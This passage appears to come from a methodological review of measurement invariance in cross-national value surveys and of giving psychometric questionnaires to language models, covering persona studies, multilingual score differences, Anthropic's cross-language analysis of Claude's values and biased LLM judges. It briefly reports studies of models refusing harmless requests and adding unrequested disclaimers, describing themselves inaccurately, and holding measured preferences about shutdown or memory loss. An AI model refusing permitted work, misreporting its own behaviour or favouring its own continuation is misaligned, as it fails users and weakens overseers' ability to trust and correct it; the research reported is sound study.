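The direction is what one would expect if translation does harm, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. The first row compares 22 pairs out of 30 with 8 out of 16, a difference that a simple significance test would not distinguish from chance, and the same countries appear in several pairs. Hedonism failed most often among the pairs with different languages. It has only two portraits, so a problem with either one makes it fail. One describes a man who likes to "spoil" himself, a word that translators may well find hard to match.

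Half of the same-language pairs also failed on at least one value. All of these were French- or German-speaking pairs, such as Germany and Austria. Britain and Ireland passed on every value, as did the Netherlands and Dutch-speaking Belgium. Either the countries in the failing pairs use the language or the answer scale differently, or their official questionnaires differ in wording, since countries that share a language don't have to agree on one text. Davidov and De Beuckelaer accept that they can't fully separate language from culture. They cite De Beuckelaer, Lievens and Swinnen's study of employees at one multinational company, in which scalar invariance held across Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States but failed whenever a comparison involved more than one language. This suggests language matters more than distance, at least for questions about workplace climate.

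The World Values Survey has a more basic problem than the European Social Survey. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) reports that Alemán and Woods (2016) found the survey's value orientations lack configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. If this is right, the questions don't form the same constructs everywhere, and researchers can't even compare how values relate to age or education.

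One of those orientations is self-expression values. A later, related measure is the index of emancipative values, which combines answers about gender equality, personal choice in matters such as divorce and abortion, children's independence and people's say in public life. Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, reported that the model behind this index is misspecified. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, recalls trying to test self-expression values across countries, but the software never reached a solution because there was too much non-invariance.

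### What a failed test means

Welzel and Inglehart, who developed these indices, argued instead in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2015) that researchers should judge an index mainly by its external links, meaning whether it correlates with the things theory predicts, such as democratic institutions. They wrote that emancipative values show strong links of this kind at the country level, even where the items correlate poorly with each other among individuals. Rudnev objected that a measure can predict well and still measure something else. In a reply that Rudnev published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), Welzel complained that the demand for internal coherence often leads scholars to discard constructs with meaningful and powerful external links.

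Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue in *Non-Invariance?* that a main source of non-invariance is the arithmetic of scales with fixed ends. If nearly everyone in a country gives the lowest answer, answers can't vary much, and items that vary little tend to correlate weakly. The loadings then differ from those in a country with mixed opinions, even if people in both countries understand the questions in the same way.

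Suppose two yes/no questions measure attitudes that follow bell curves and correlate at 0.5 in each of two countries. In the first country, half the people say yes to each question, and the answers correlate at 0.33. In the second, only 5% say yes to each, and the answers correlate at 0.20. The questions mean the same thing in both countries, but an analysis of the answers would suggest that the attitudes are less closely related in the second.

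So a large real difference in values can make a scale fail the test, and a failure alone doesn't prove that people understood the questions differently. Statistical models for ordered categories can correct this distortion. They treat each answer as a continuous attitude divided into categories at certain thresholds, and they estimate the correlation between the attitudes themselves. In the example, they would recover the correlation of 0.5 in both countries. The distortion also seems unlikely to explain failures between countries as similar as Germany and Austria, whose average answers are probably not at opposite ends of the scale.

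Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reject several of the arguments in *Non-Invariance?* as conceptually and statistically wrong. They answer the appeal to external links mainly by arguing that those links already depend on comparable scores. If people in all countries are equally traditional, but the answer labels are milder in the languages of poorer countries, then poorer countries will score higher on traditionalism. A researcher who expected traditionalism to fall with wealth would find that link and take it as proof that the scale works.

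Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) make a similar argument in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*. They agree that a narrow use of factor analysis can mislead if the data violate its assumptions. But they use simulations, earlier research on intelligence and response styles, and World Values Survey data on personal choice to argue that bias can also distort the external links. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, answered both critiques with a mathematical proof that non-invariance arises from differences between group averages on scales with fixed ends. Their proof establishes that the arithmetic can cause a failure of invariance, but not how many actual failures it explains.

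Correlations with external variables are less useful for comparing two languages than they are for Welzel and Inglehart. A researcher with data from 90 countries can check whether scores follow wealth or democracy, but one English score and one German score give only a single gap, which can't be correlated with anything.

The two sides also disagree about whether value scores are reflective or formative measures. In a reflective measure, the construct causes the answers. For example, people reject divorce and insist on old customs because they are traditional, so those answers should correlate. In a formative measure, the items make up the construct, as income and education make up social status whether or not they correlate. *Comparability of Formative Measures in Cross-National Surveys* (Sokolov, 2021) contrasts the two and uses "compositional substitutability" for the idea that one component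 can compensate for another. If emancipative values are formative, a country with strong support for gender equality and little for sexual freedom can have the same score as one with the reverse, and low correlations between the items are not a defect. Meuleman and colleagues dispute that values work this way.

Even if Welzel is right about this, translation errors still distort scores. If the German wording of one component is too mild, the German total is too high, just as in a reflective scale. But the researcher can no longer use the agreement between items to find the error, so the comparison depends even more on good translation.

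Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023), in *Why full, partial, or approximate measurement invariance are not a prerequisite*, argue that group comparisons can be meaningful and valid without invariance. The Danish and Spanish data show one difficulty with the usual remedy of freeing intercepts. Two of the five freed intercepts belong to portraits of people who are modest and who behave properly, so the comparison of conformity and tradition rests on the two remaining portraits, about obeying rules and following customs. If Danes and Spaniards really differ in how they value modesty, removing that difference makes the scale fit better but gives a less complete description of the two countries.

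Funder and Gardiner (2024) also doubt that comparisons require invariance. Bratt's *Benefits of a pragmatic approach* cites them for a practical drawback of factor scores, the estimates of construct levels that these models produce. Factor scores are on a different scale in each data set, which makes it awkward to follow countries over time. A plain average of the answers avoids this problem. *The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) goes further, arguing that measurement invariance is rarely appropriate for comparative research in psychology.

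The conventional position still has strong support. In *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science*, Maassen, D'Urso and colleagues maintain that a scale must show invariance before researchers can compare averages meaningfully and without bias. Many researchers never run the test. In *A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables* (2024), Sterner and colleagues suggest one reason is that the standard analysis doesn't explain why invariance fails, so researchers have no obvious next step when it does.

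Much of the disagreement matters less once researchers report how far the bias could shift the scores, as well as whether the invariance test failed. In the invented example, one mild statement in four moved the average by 0.15 points. An error of that size could reverse Spain's lead of 0.10 on conformity and tradition, but it would leave most of the lead of 0.91 on security. Researchers can calculate a difference with all the original items, without the suspect items, and with the suspect items' intercepts allowed to differ between languages. If the gap between two languages stays roughly the same in all three calculations, a failed test is a poor reason to dismiss it. These calculations would not remove a bias common to all the items, which the answer labels could cause, so researchers need to check the labels separately.

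## Whether invariance can be tested on a language model

Every test of measurement invariance for human surveys relies on people who differ from one another, but a single language model is only one respondent. Software can only estimate a loading from respondents at different levels of the construct.

Suppose a model's average answer to a statement about tradition is 2.8 in English and 3.4 in German. If the English statement has an intercept of 2.0 and a loading of 0.8, as in the earlier example, the model is at level 1.0. The German statement may have a higher intercept (2.6) or a higher loading (1.4), or the model may express more traditional values in German (level 1.75). Any one of these differences alone would give exactly 3.4. More runs would make the two averages more precise but wouldn't help us tell which explanation is right.

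Researchers have tried to get around this problem by running a model repeatedly, having it answer as invented people, rewording the prompts, or collecting answers from many models. Factor analysis can produce factors from almost any table of answers, but those factors reflect whatever differed between the rows, which may have little to do with traditionalism.

### Repeated runs

A model that answers a questionnaire 100 times produces a table that looks like a survey of 100 people. But if each statement goes into a separate request, the rows differ only by chance. Answers to different statements then don't correlate, so the estimated factor loadings are near zero however good the questionnaire is, as they would be if one person filled in the form 100 times.

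The amount of variation also depends heavily on the model. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) gave five models a questionnaire about learning, with answers from 1 to 7. The standard deviation on the self-regulation questions was 0.52 for GPT and 1.78 for Gemini. This difference comes from how the two models generate text, and it would be odd to conclude that Gemini contains a more diverse population.

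Answers do correlate across runs if the model goes through the whole questionnaire in one conversation, because every answer becomes part of the text that the model continues. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, used this set-up and treated each conversation as a respondent. Four small open models answered 143 questions adapted from the World Values Survey in English, German and Czech. For every pair of questions, Libovický calculated the correlation between the answers across conversations and the same correlation across people in six countries. The self-correlation distance measures how far apart the two sets of correlations are:

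distance = √Σ (r_model − r_people)²,

where the sum runs over all pairs of questions. The published values must be on some reduced scale, since the ones on the diagonal of a table of 143 questions would alone give it a size of about 12, and the human tables have a size of about 1.7. Only comparisons between the values are meaningful.

The self-correlation distance between two human populations ranged from 0.64 (China and Iran) to 0.95 (the United States and Iran). Between models and people, it ranged from about 1.1 to 2.1. Mistral's average answers came closest to the American ones when it reasoned before answering, and were then about as close as two Western countries' averages are to each other. Yet its self-correlation distance from Americans was 1.62, because its answers to different questions were much more strongly correlated than people's. A model can therefore match a country's averages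 without reproducing how opinions there correlate. Asking in a country's own language had no consistent effect on the distance.

Some of the gap may come from the method. If a model's earlier answers are in its context, it may repeat their general direction, which would strengthen the correlations between answers. Chance also adds to the gap, since a correlation based on 100 runs has a standard error of about 0.1, compared with about 0.03 for 1,500 people.

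### Invented people

A researcher can also assign the model different personas to answer as. The rows then vary because the personas differ, and the answers show how the model represents such people.

*Plausible but Not Valid* compares the loadings from language models' answers with those from real people's answers. The human data come from 263 Lithuanian employees who answered 68 items about their work performance, engagement and attitudes to change. The study gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of these employees, with details such as age, education and position, and had the models fill in the questionnaire for each. It compared the loadings using Tucker's congruence coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of loadings have the same pattern. To see how high the coefficient gets by chance, it shuffled the items and recalculated the coefficient 500 times.

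| Questionnaire | Average congruence | Average after shuffling | Models that beat chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | 30 of 30 |
| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 37 |

For work performance, seven models gave no usable solution. Engagement has the highest congruence, but its evidence is much weaker than that for work performance because shuffled items produce nearly as high a congruence. By a common criterion, 67% of the pairs of related subscales in the simulated employees' answers were too similar to count as separate constructs, compared with 33% for the real employees. The study also attempted a formal invariance test between models and people, but left it out of the scoring because the factor models did not converge reliably on the shorter subscales. Its October 2026 follow-up, *Probable but Not Valid*,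 cites earlier work that also found poor psychometric properties when models answered as personas based on real people's demographics.

The Lithuanian study also had models answer for 30 of the profiles in both Lithuanian and English. The average answer to an item differed by 0.26 points between the languages, but by only 0.05 between two repeats in the same language. The profiles were the same in both languages, so a difference in respondents can't explain the shift, but the translation of the statements, the answer labels or the profiles could. We also can't tell from a shift in averages whether the loadings changed.

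The one advantage of personas over the other substitutes is that the researcher can set the level of the construct. A model could answer as ten people ranging from very untraditional to very traditional, once in English and once in German, and the researcher could estimate loadings in both languages. This would test whether the model portrays traditional people the same way in both. But the German instruction has to describe the same degree of traditionalism as the English one, so the instructions raise the problem of translation equivalence again. The result would also be weak evidence of the values the model expresses when nobody gives it a role.

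### Reworded prompts and other models

If the rows of the table are different wordings of the prompt, the factors will mostly reflect wording. Nguyen and Ahmad found that friendly and combative instructions both moved the models, on average, towards secular values and self-expression. Several answers moved together because the tone changed, and a researcher using factor analysis could mistake this shared movement for a value.

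Treating different models as the respondents seems more natural, since models can differ in the values they express. But there are few models, and they are related. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, note that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them derived from a handful of originals. Most studies use a few dozen at most. Even if the models are independent, an observed correlation of 0.4 across 25 models has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.69.

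The main difference between models' answers may also have little to do with what a questionnaire is meant to measure. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on personality, values, well-being and other subjects. A single component accounted for 47.1% of the variance in the questionnaire scores, and the next for 12%. Models at one end of the first component tended to agree more with statements about inner experience and less with socially desirable ones. This description of the component is only partial, because six properties of the items, as rated by people, explained 22% of the variation in how strongly items were tied to it. Still, a traditionalism questionnaire given to these models could easily produce one strong factor that mostly reflected something other than traditionalism.

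Reversed statements reveal a similar problem. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, reports another result from Meyer and colleagues' comparison of 56 models with people. Among people, scores on normal and reversed statements were negatively correlated (−0.69 to −0.82), as they should be. Among models, the correlation was positive (+0.61 to +0.81), so models that agreed more with the statements also tended to agree more with their opposites.

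It would still be worth having 50 models answer a questionnaire in two languages and running the usual invariance test. A pass would suggest that the questionnaire distinguishes between models in the same way in both languages. But a researcher who applied that result to a single model would have to assume that it behaves like the rest.

### The case against giving models human tests

Sühr and colleagues think researchers should stop reading models' scores on human tests as measurements of human traits. Their argument has four steps:

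1. Developers calibrate a psychological test on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults. The choice of items and the meaning of a score depend on how those people answered.
2. A score from another population measures the same trait only if the test is invariant across the two.
3. Language models are not part of the original population, and researchers who give them human tests have not shown invariance. In the authors' own checks, it failed.
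4. A model's score on a human test is therefore not a measurement of the human trait, and researchers need tests developed for AI.

They add that the trait itself may not apply to language models. Psychologists define personality by differences in how people think, feel and behave, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be in a program.

Human-like averages don't refute the objection. If a model chooses 4 on a five-point scale for every statement and half the statements are reversed, its average score is (4 + 2)/2 = 3. Human averages on the personality test that Sühr and colleagues discuss lie between 2.89 and 3.66, so the model's score would look fairly typical of a person.

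The demonstration uses the same test, which has 60 items for five traits. GPT-4 completed it 100 times at temperature 1, with its earlier answers visible. One item, meant to measure open-mindedness, describes somebody who "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". In a sample of 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait explained 0.60² = 36% of the variance in the answers. Across GPT-4's runs, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained about 6%. The analysis had to leave out 18 items because GPT-4's answer to each was the same in every run.

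The demonstration treats runs as people, a choice that its authors call disputable. If GPT-4 had a perfectly stable level of open-mindedness, it would not vary between runs, and the loading would be low even if the item measured the trait well. The 18 constant items fit that explanation as well as they fit the authors' own. The result shows that the runs don't behave like a human population, but it can't show that GPT-4 lacks the trait or that the item fails to measure it. Sühr and colleagues report that they found no invariance with personas either, but personas have a different problem, because they vary what the model is told. The argument doesn't depend on the demonstration. Anyone who wants to interpret a model's score as a human trait has to supply evidence of invariance, and a single respondent can't provide it.

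Comparing outputs across languages can be useful without assuming that the model has any trait. Sühr and colleagues accept a similar point about benchmarks, which can rank models trained on the same data even if they don't measure intelligence. Suppose a model tells German speakers that adult children must care for their sick parents, but tells English speakers that adult children don't have to. The two groups get different advice, whether or not the model has a trait like traditionalism. To show this difference, a researcher needs equivalent questions and stable answers, but not a factor model.

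The reply covers only the questions asked. If a researcher adds up the answers, calls the sum traditionalism and expects it to predict the model's advice on other matters, they need separate evidence for doing so.

### A questionnaire written for models

A test built for models might help with this problem. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each item 30 times. Contreras found five factors in the answers: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

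The factors were nearly identical in the first 15 runs and the last 15, with congruence of at least 0.957. Both halves come from the same 25 models, so this shows that the answers are stable but doesn't show that new models would fit the pattern. Most factors held up when Contreras left out one developer at a time, but the congruence for verbosity fell to 0.611 without OpenAI's four models. The overall fit was poor, with a CFI of 0.528 for the strict model, far below the usual cutoff of 0.90.

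Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary prompts and had 151 people rate a sample of them for the same five qualities. On average, the models' descriptions of themselves correlated with these ratings at only 0.09 (confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, but with only 25 models this could be due to chance.

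Replacing human traits with ones designed for models was therefore not enough to make a questionnaire predict behaviour. But this study tested self-descriptions, such as "I tend to add disclaimers". A model's opinion on whether children should care for their parents may match the advice it gives more closely than its self-descriptions match its habits, though that would also need checking.

### Score differences in eight languages

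Xie, Ma and colleagues' *AIPsychoBench* (2025) is one of the broadest comparisons of questionnaire scores across languages. They gave six models 21 psychological questionnaires, with 777 items in 112 subcategories, in English, Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. They used Microsoft's translation software to produce the seven non-English versions, and two researchers checked a sample. They set the temperature to zero and averaged the scores over five runs.

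For each subcategory, they measured the deviation from English as

deviation = average of (score in the language − score in English) / highest possible score × 100%.

They report deviations of 5% to 20.2% in 43 of the 112 subcategories, or between a quarter of a point and one point on a scale from 1 to 5. The largest deviation was in Arabic, on questions about how much a person's self-worth depends on God's love. Scores for the emotional side of perfectionism were about 9% higher in Japanese and Chinese, and extraversion scores were 8.2% higher in Russian. Optimism scores were 6.4% lower in Japanese and 5.8% lower in German.

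These differences may not be cultural, even though some match common ideas about the cultures concerned, because changing the prompt within one language also moved the scores. Models often refused to answer questions about themselves, so Xie and colleagues told them to act as a person taking a psychological test. This raised the share of valid answers from 70% to 90% and shifted the scores by 4% or more in 26 of the 112 subcategories. Comparing seven languages with English also gives each subcategory seven chances to produce a large deviation.

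Contreras cites Xie and colleagues for "translation non-invariance", but a deviation in scores can't establish that. In the example at the start of this section, a German average 0.6 points above the English one could come from a difference in the intercept, the loading or the value expressed, and only the first two are failures of invariance. Equal scores don't establish invariance either. If the German intercept is 0.6 higher and the model is 0.75 units less traditional in German, its average answer is 2.6 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 2.8, the same as in English. Xie and colleagues did not run an invariance test. Their figures do show that scores in different languages aren't interchangeable, which matters when comparing models tested in different languages.

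### Splitting up the variance of one model's answers

Researchers can still find out how much of a model's variation between languages would remain with a new translation or another run. They can use generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, which involves deliberately varying each source of error and estimating how much variance it adds. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, explains how to apply it to scores produced by language models.

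For a values questionnaire, a researcher could take the earlier design with four independent versions per language and apply it to 20 items in eight languages, with ten runs of each version, or 6,400 answers in all. The variance of the answers then splits into six parts:

σ² = σ²(item) + σ²(language) + σ²(item × language) + σ²(translation) + σ²(item × translation) + σ²(run).

The table gives invented values for a scale from 1 to 5.

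| Source | What it captures | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Some statements get more agreement in every language | 0.60 |
| Language | All answers shift together in a language | 0.02 |
| Item × language | Only some answers shift in a language | 0.08 |
| Translation | All answers shift with the version, for example because of milder labels | 0.02 |
| Item × translation | The wording of a statement changes its answer | 0.10 |
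| Run | Chance, and anything else the design leaves out | 0.18 |

For any one item, the differences that belong to the language have a variance of 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.10. Translation adds 0.12 and chance adds 0.18, but averaging reduces both. With t translations and r runs of each, the share of the observed variance between languages that is due to language is

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.12/t + 0.18/(t × r)).

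| Translations per language | Runs of each | Answers per item and language | Share due to language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 45% |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 57% |
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 76% |

Four answers from four translations are more useful here than a hundred answers from one. Repeating a single translation cannot raise the share above 45% (0.10/0.22), because the translator's choices are the same in every run.

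Kishore found the same pattern in simulated data on models that grade students' writing. Five runs of one prompt on one model raised the reliability coefficient only from 0.74 to 0.78, while four runs spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, used real answers, asking eight models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or losing their memory between conversations, in five question formats with five repeats. Three models gave too few usable answers for the main analysis. In the other five, 87.6% of the variance specific to a model depended on the format. Simulated data without any format effect rarely gave more than 36.5%. Doubling the repeats raised the reliability of a model's preferences from 0.35 to 0.38, and doubling the formats would raise it to 0.52. These formats differ much more than two translations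 of a sentence do, so the 87.6% doesn't show how large translation effects are. But the results suggest that extra runs are a poor substitute for varying the question.

The analysis depends on which versions the researcher counts as the same question. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires all variants to measure the same construct with the same answer format, so the data should exclude any translation that bilingual reviewers reject. The researcher should also interleave the versions, because running them in separate sessions leaves the effects of language and translation mixed. Levy Yeyati and colleagues note this problem with their second translation.

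A researcher who cares only about the official German questionnaire can treat its wording as fixed. Translation effects then count as part of the result instead of as error, which raises the reliability, but the conclusion is about that text and not about German. A variance estimated from two or three languages is very imprecise. Kishore's simulation shows the same problem for models. With three models, the confidence interval for differences in their overall severity ran from 0.02 to 4.1. In a study of only English and German, it is better to report the gap between the two languages instead of a variance across languages, along with how much the gap varies between translations.

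The part labelled "language" can still contain measurement error. It includes any mistake that all the translators share, as could happen with "social security". If a second program scores the model's free-text answers, it also includes that program's errors. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) gives this warning about a study of brands, whose scoring program was trained on tweets but used on long answers full of lists.

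The item × language part is the closest thing to an invariance test for a single model. If it is near zero, all the answers shift by about the same amount, which could be a real difference in values or a habit of agreeing more in one language. If it is large, the answers to some statements shift and others don't. A concept may have changed meaning in every translation, or the model may express more traditional views about family in German but not about religion. The researcher then has to read the statements whose answers shifted most and ask the model about the same subjects in other ways.

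## Differences between languages in ordinary conversations

If a study of real conversations finds a difference between languages, questionnaire translation can't be the cause. When someone asks Claude in Hindi whether to leave a job, no researcher has translated the question. A conversation in German doesn't require a researcher to choose between *Pflicht* and *Verpflichtung*, and there are no answer labels that could be milder in one language than in another.

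Two other problems remain. Hindi and Russian speakers may ask for different things. The labelling model, which Anthropic uses partly to keep its staff from reading private conversations, also may not work the same way in every language.

### How Anthropic turned conversations into scores

The list of values comes from an earlier study of Claude, *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025). It defined a value as any consideration that guides a reply and concerns what is desirable rather than what is true. If a user complains that their role at work doesn't suit them and Claude suggests reshaping it, the label might be "personal agency". If Claude suggests using the mismatch to learn new skills, it might be "professional growth". The labelling model found 3,307 different values in about 308,000 conversations from February 2025.

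For the July 2026 study, Anthropic merged these by hand into 339 broader values. It sampled 309,815 conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task, about 5,000 for each of three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) in each of the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the conversations date from two weeks in May 2026, and Sonnet 4.6 labelled them. It marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in Claude's replies and also recorded the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

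Anthropic used these records to control for differences in what people ask. Suppose that in both Hindi and Russian, Claude is warm in 60% of replies about family and 20% of replies about work. If half of the Hindi conversations and a quarter of the Russian ones are about family, and the rest are about work, 40% of the Hindi replies and 30% of the Russian ones will be warm. Controlling for topic removes this gap.

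Controlling for topic can't remove differences within a topic, for example if Hindi speakers mostly describe a first idea for a business and Russian speakers a finished plan. The controls may also miss differences in tone. In the 2025 study, the labelling model recorded only values that users stated outright, and it recorded none in 54.9% of conversations. Huang and colleagues also found that Claude often responds to a user's value by expressing the same one. If Hindi speakers write in a friendlier tone without stating any value, Claude's warmth may partly be a response to theirs.

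Anthropic then looked for values that tend to appear together and summarised them in four axes. The table lists the languages Anthropic names for each end of each axis.

| Axis | First side | Second side | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Accommodating the user | Guarding against harm | Arabic / English |
| Warmth or rigour | Encouragement and care | Accuracy and precision | Hindi, Arabic / English, Russian |
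| Depth or brevity | Nuance and explanation | Doing only what the user asked | English / Arabic |
| Candour or execution | Admitting uncertainty | A polished, confident answer | Dutch / Indonesian |

The values expressed in different languages varied most in the balance between warmth and rigour and between candour and execution. Anthropic doesn't yet know why. It suggests that training for consistent values may work less well in languages with little training text, or that some languages' texts include more professional writing.

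A conversation's position on an axis depends on the balance of labels from both sides. "Encouragement", for example, counts towards warmth and "accuracy" towards rigour, so Hindi replies could land on the warm side only because Claude corrects people less often in Hindi. The two sides also aren't always opposites, as The Decoder notes, because a conversation can show both depth and brevity, or both candour and execution.

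The four axes capture about 15% of the variation that remains after the controls. If the 339 values were unrelated and varied equally, any four of them would capture 4/339, or 1.2%, so the axes reflect real patterns. But Claude could have the same position on all four axes in two languages and still appeal to filial piety, one of the values on the 2025 list, much more often in one than in the other.

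### How large the differences are

Anthropic gives each model's position in standard deviations from the average conversation. Sonnet 4.6 is 0.14 towards deference and Opus 4.7 is 0.24 towards caution, a gap of 0.38. If the positions follow bell curves, a random Opus 4.7 conversation will be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Anthropic calls the differences between models small compared with the variation between conversations.

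The study's text ranks the languages but does not give the size of the differences between them. With about 15,500 conversations per language, the standard error of a language's average is only about 0.008 standard deviations, so the study could detect a gap of 0.03 standard deviations between two languages. With a gap that small, a random reply in the warmer language would be warmer than a random reply in the other only 51% of the time. A statistically reliable gap can therefore be too small for users to notice. A slight bias in the labelling could also produce a gap of this size.

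### Whether the labelling model treats languages alike

Measurement invariance applies to a labelling model much as it does to a questionnaire. Equally warm replies should be equally likely to be labelled warm in Hindi and in English. If the labelling model has a lower threshold for warmth in Hindi, Claude will look warmer in Hindi even if its replies are equally warm in both languages.

This matters less when Anthropic compares its models with each other, because each model's sample has the same mix of languages and a bias in Hindi would affect all three. Anthropic points out that its results match what people say about the models, for example that Opus 4.7 hedges more. That is some evidence that the labels distinguish between models, but not that they mean the same in Hindi and English.

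Other models have failed a similar test. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) took requests and replies that professionals had translated into 22 languages and had eight models rate the quality of every version. For the four models that used a scale from 1 to 5, average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages. Nearly every model scored Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic near the top and English, French, Italian and Spanish near the bottom. Models tended to give higher scores when they were less certain about the text, but this did not fully explain the differences.

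The order is close to Anthropic's, with Hindi and Arabic at one end and English at the other. But Zhou and colleagues measured quality rather than warmth. A model that labels generously in Hindi might apply "accuracy" as freely as "encouragement", and the two would then partly cancel on the axis from warmth to rigour. Generosity could explain Anthropic's result only if it affected the labels for warmth more than the labels for rigour. The models in the experiment are also older than Sonnet 4.6.

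A labelling model can rank replies well within each language and still apply different standards across languages. One model picked the better of two replies 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. But when Zhou and colleagues accepted every reply above a fixed score, 23% of English replies and 67% of Ukrainian replies passed. Marking a label as present or absent depends on a similar cut-off.

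Judging values may also be harder in some languages. In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026), GPT-5.4's accuracy at judging whether a text's values were appropriate ranged from 66% in Chinese to 83% in French. With short instructions, models mostly erred by missing violations, but with a detailed rubric, several instead wrongly flagged too many acceptable texts.

*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) found that models changed 10 to 14% of their verdicts when the language changed, and recommended testing the judging model as well as the models it judges. Using a larger model may not help, since *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) cites earlier evidence that neither size nor multilingual training makes verdicts more consistent across languages. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) found that Jev, a cheaper judging model, was nearly as consistent as GPT-6.1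 in languages with plenty of training text but fell further behind in most others.

In 2025, human reviewers agreed with 98.8% of the values that Anthropic's labelling model had found. This shows that the labels were plausible, but a reviewer who approves "warmth" for a Hindi reply hasn't checked whether the same reply would get that label in English. Anthropic's 2026 check addressed this more directly. The Decoder reports that Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but could not rule out some remaining bias.

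### A test with translated replies and native raters

A fuller test would have translators put, say, 800 English replies into Hindi while preserving the tone. The labelling model would label both versions without being told which was the original. Native speakers would apply the same definitions to the version in their own language. Here is an invented result.

| Replies labelled "warm" | Labelling model | Native raters |
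|---|---|---|
| English originals | 40% | 40% |
| Hindi translations | 49% | 43% |
| Gap | 9 points | 3 points |

The 3-point gap in the raters' labels suggests that translation made the replies slightly warmer, perhaps because Hindi has more polite forms. The other 6 points come from the labelling model's bias. If real conversations showed a 15-point gap between Hindi and English, about 9 points would remain after subtracting this bias. The 9-point gap in the table has a margin of error of about 2.3 points, given 800 replies and a labelling model that changes its label on 12% of them. The researcher should repeat the test with Hindi replies translated into English, since translators may add or remove warmth only when translating in one direction.

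Raters who speak different languages may also apply different standards. If Hindi speakers are used to more effusive politeness, they may call a reply neutral that English speakers would call warm. Having bilinguals rate both versions can help, as can counting concrete behaviours such as compliments and corrections. The test also has to cover each language separately. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a study in which models agreed with human raters much less in Bengali and Odia than in other languages.

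### Manner and substance

Anthropic illustrates its findings with a hypothetical example of two people who ask Claude for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian. They may come away with different impressions of the plan's quality because Claude expresses different values in how it frames the assessment. Anthropic has not yet measured how such differences affect users.

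Suppose both replies say that the rent is too high and advise against signing the lease, but the Hindi one begins by praising the idea. The replies differ in manner. If the Hindi reply doesn't mention the rent, the two differ in substance, and the Hindi speaker may lose money. Manner can also affect the reader's decision, because someone who reads three compliments before the warning may take it less seriously.

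The axis from warmth to rigour combines differences in manner and content. Anthropic describes warmth as polite language, humour and affirmation, which are largely matters of manner, and rigour as challenging assumptions, correcting details and asking for evidence. A user who gets less rigour gets less information. To separate manner from content, a researcher could list the plan's main faults beforehand and have raters record which ones each reply mentions and what it recommends. Native speakers could then rate the plan after reading the replies. If the replies mention the same faults but Hindi readers rate the plan higher, the framing is a likely cause, provided the two groups rate the plan alike before they see a reply.

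Baluta (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, compared Sonnet 4.6's replies to 12 prompts in six European languages, with three runs each. French replies averaged 266 words and German ones 205, but German often needs fewer words for the same content (*Krankenversicherung* is *assurance maladie* in French), so French users didn't necessarily learn more. The replies also differed in substance when a prompt had an ambiguous reference. In German, Claude declined to choose a reading in all three runs, while in Spanish it chose one without saying so, which could leave a Spanish speaker with a confident answer to a question they hadn't asked. Baluta attributes this to different norms of conversation, but one prompt and three runs are weak evidence for that.

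### Sending the same request in several languages

Baluta's study is one of several small studies from 2026 that sent models matched prompts, meaning the same request in several languages. The requests can't differ in topic or in who is asking, but they again have to be translated.

In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked three models for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage or a disagreement with a manager. Some prompts included a sentence like "I am from India", in English or in the local language, so the language could change while the country stayed the same. Two other models rated the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). In the local language, Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice was 0.14 points less individualist than in English, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's was 0.09 points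 more individualist, which was not statistically significant.

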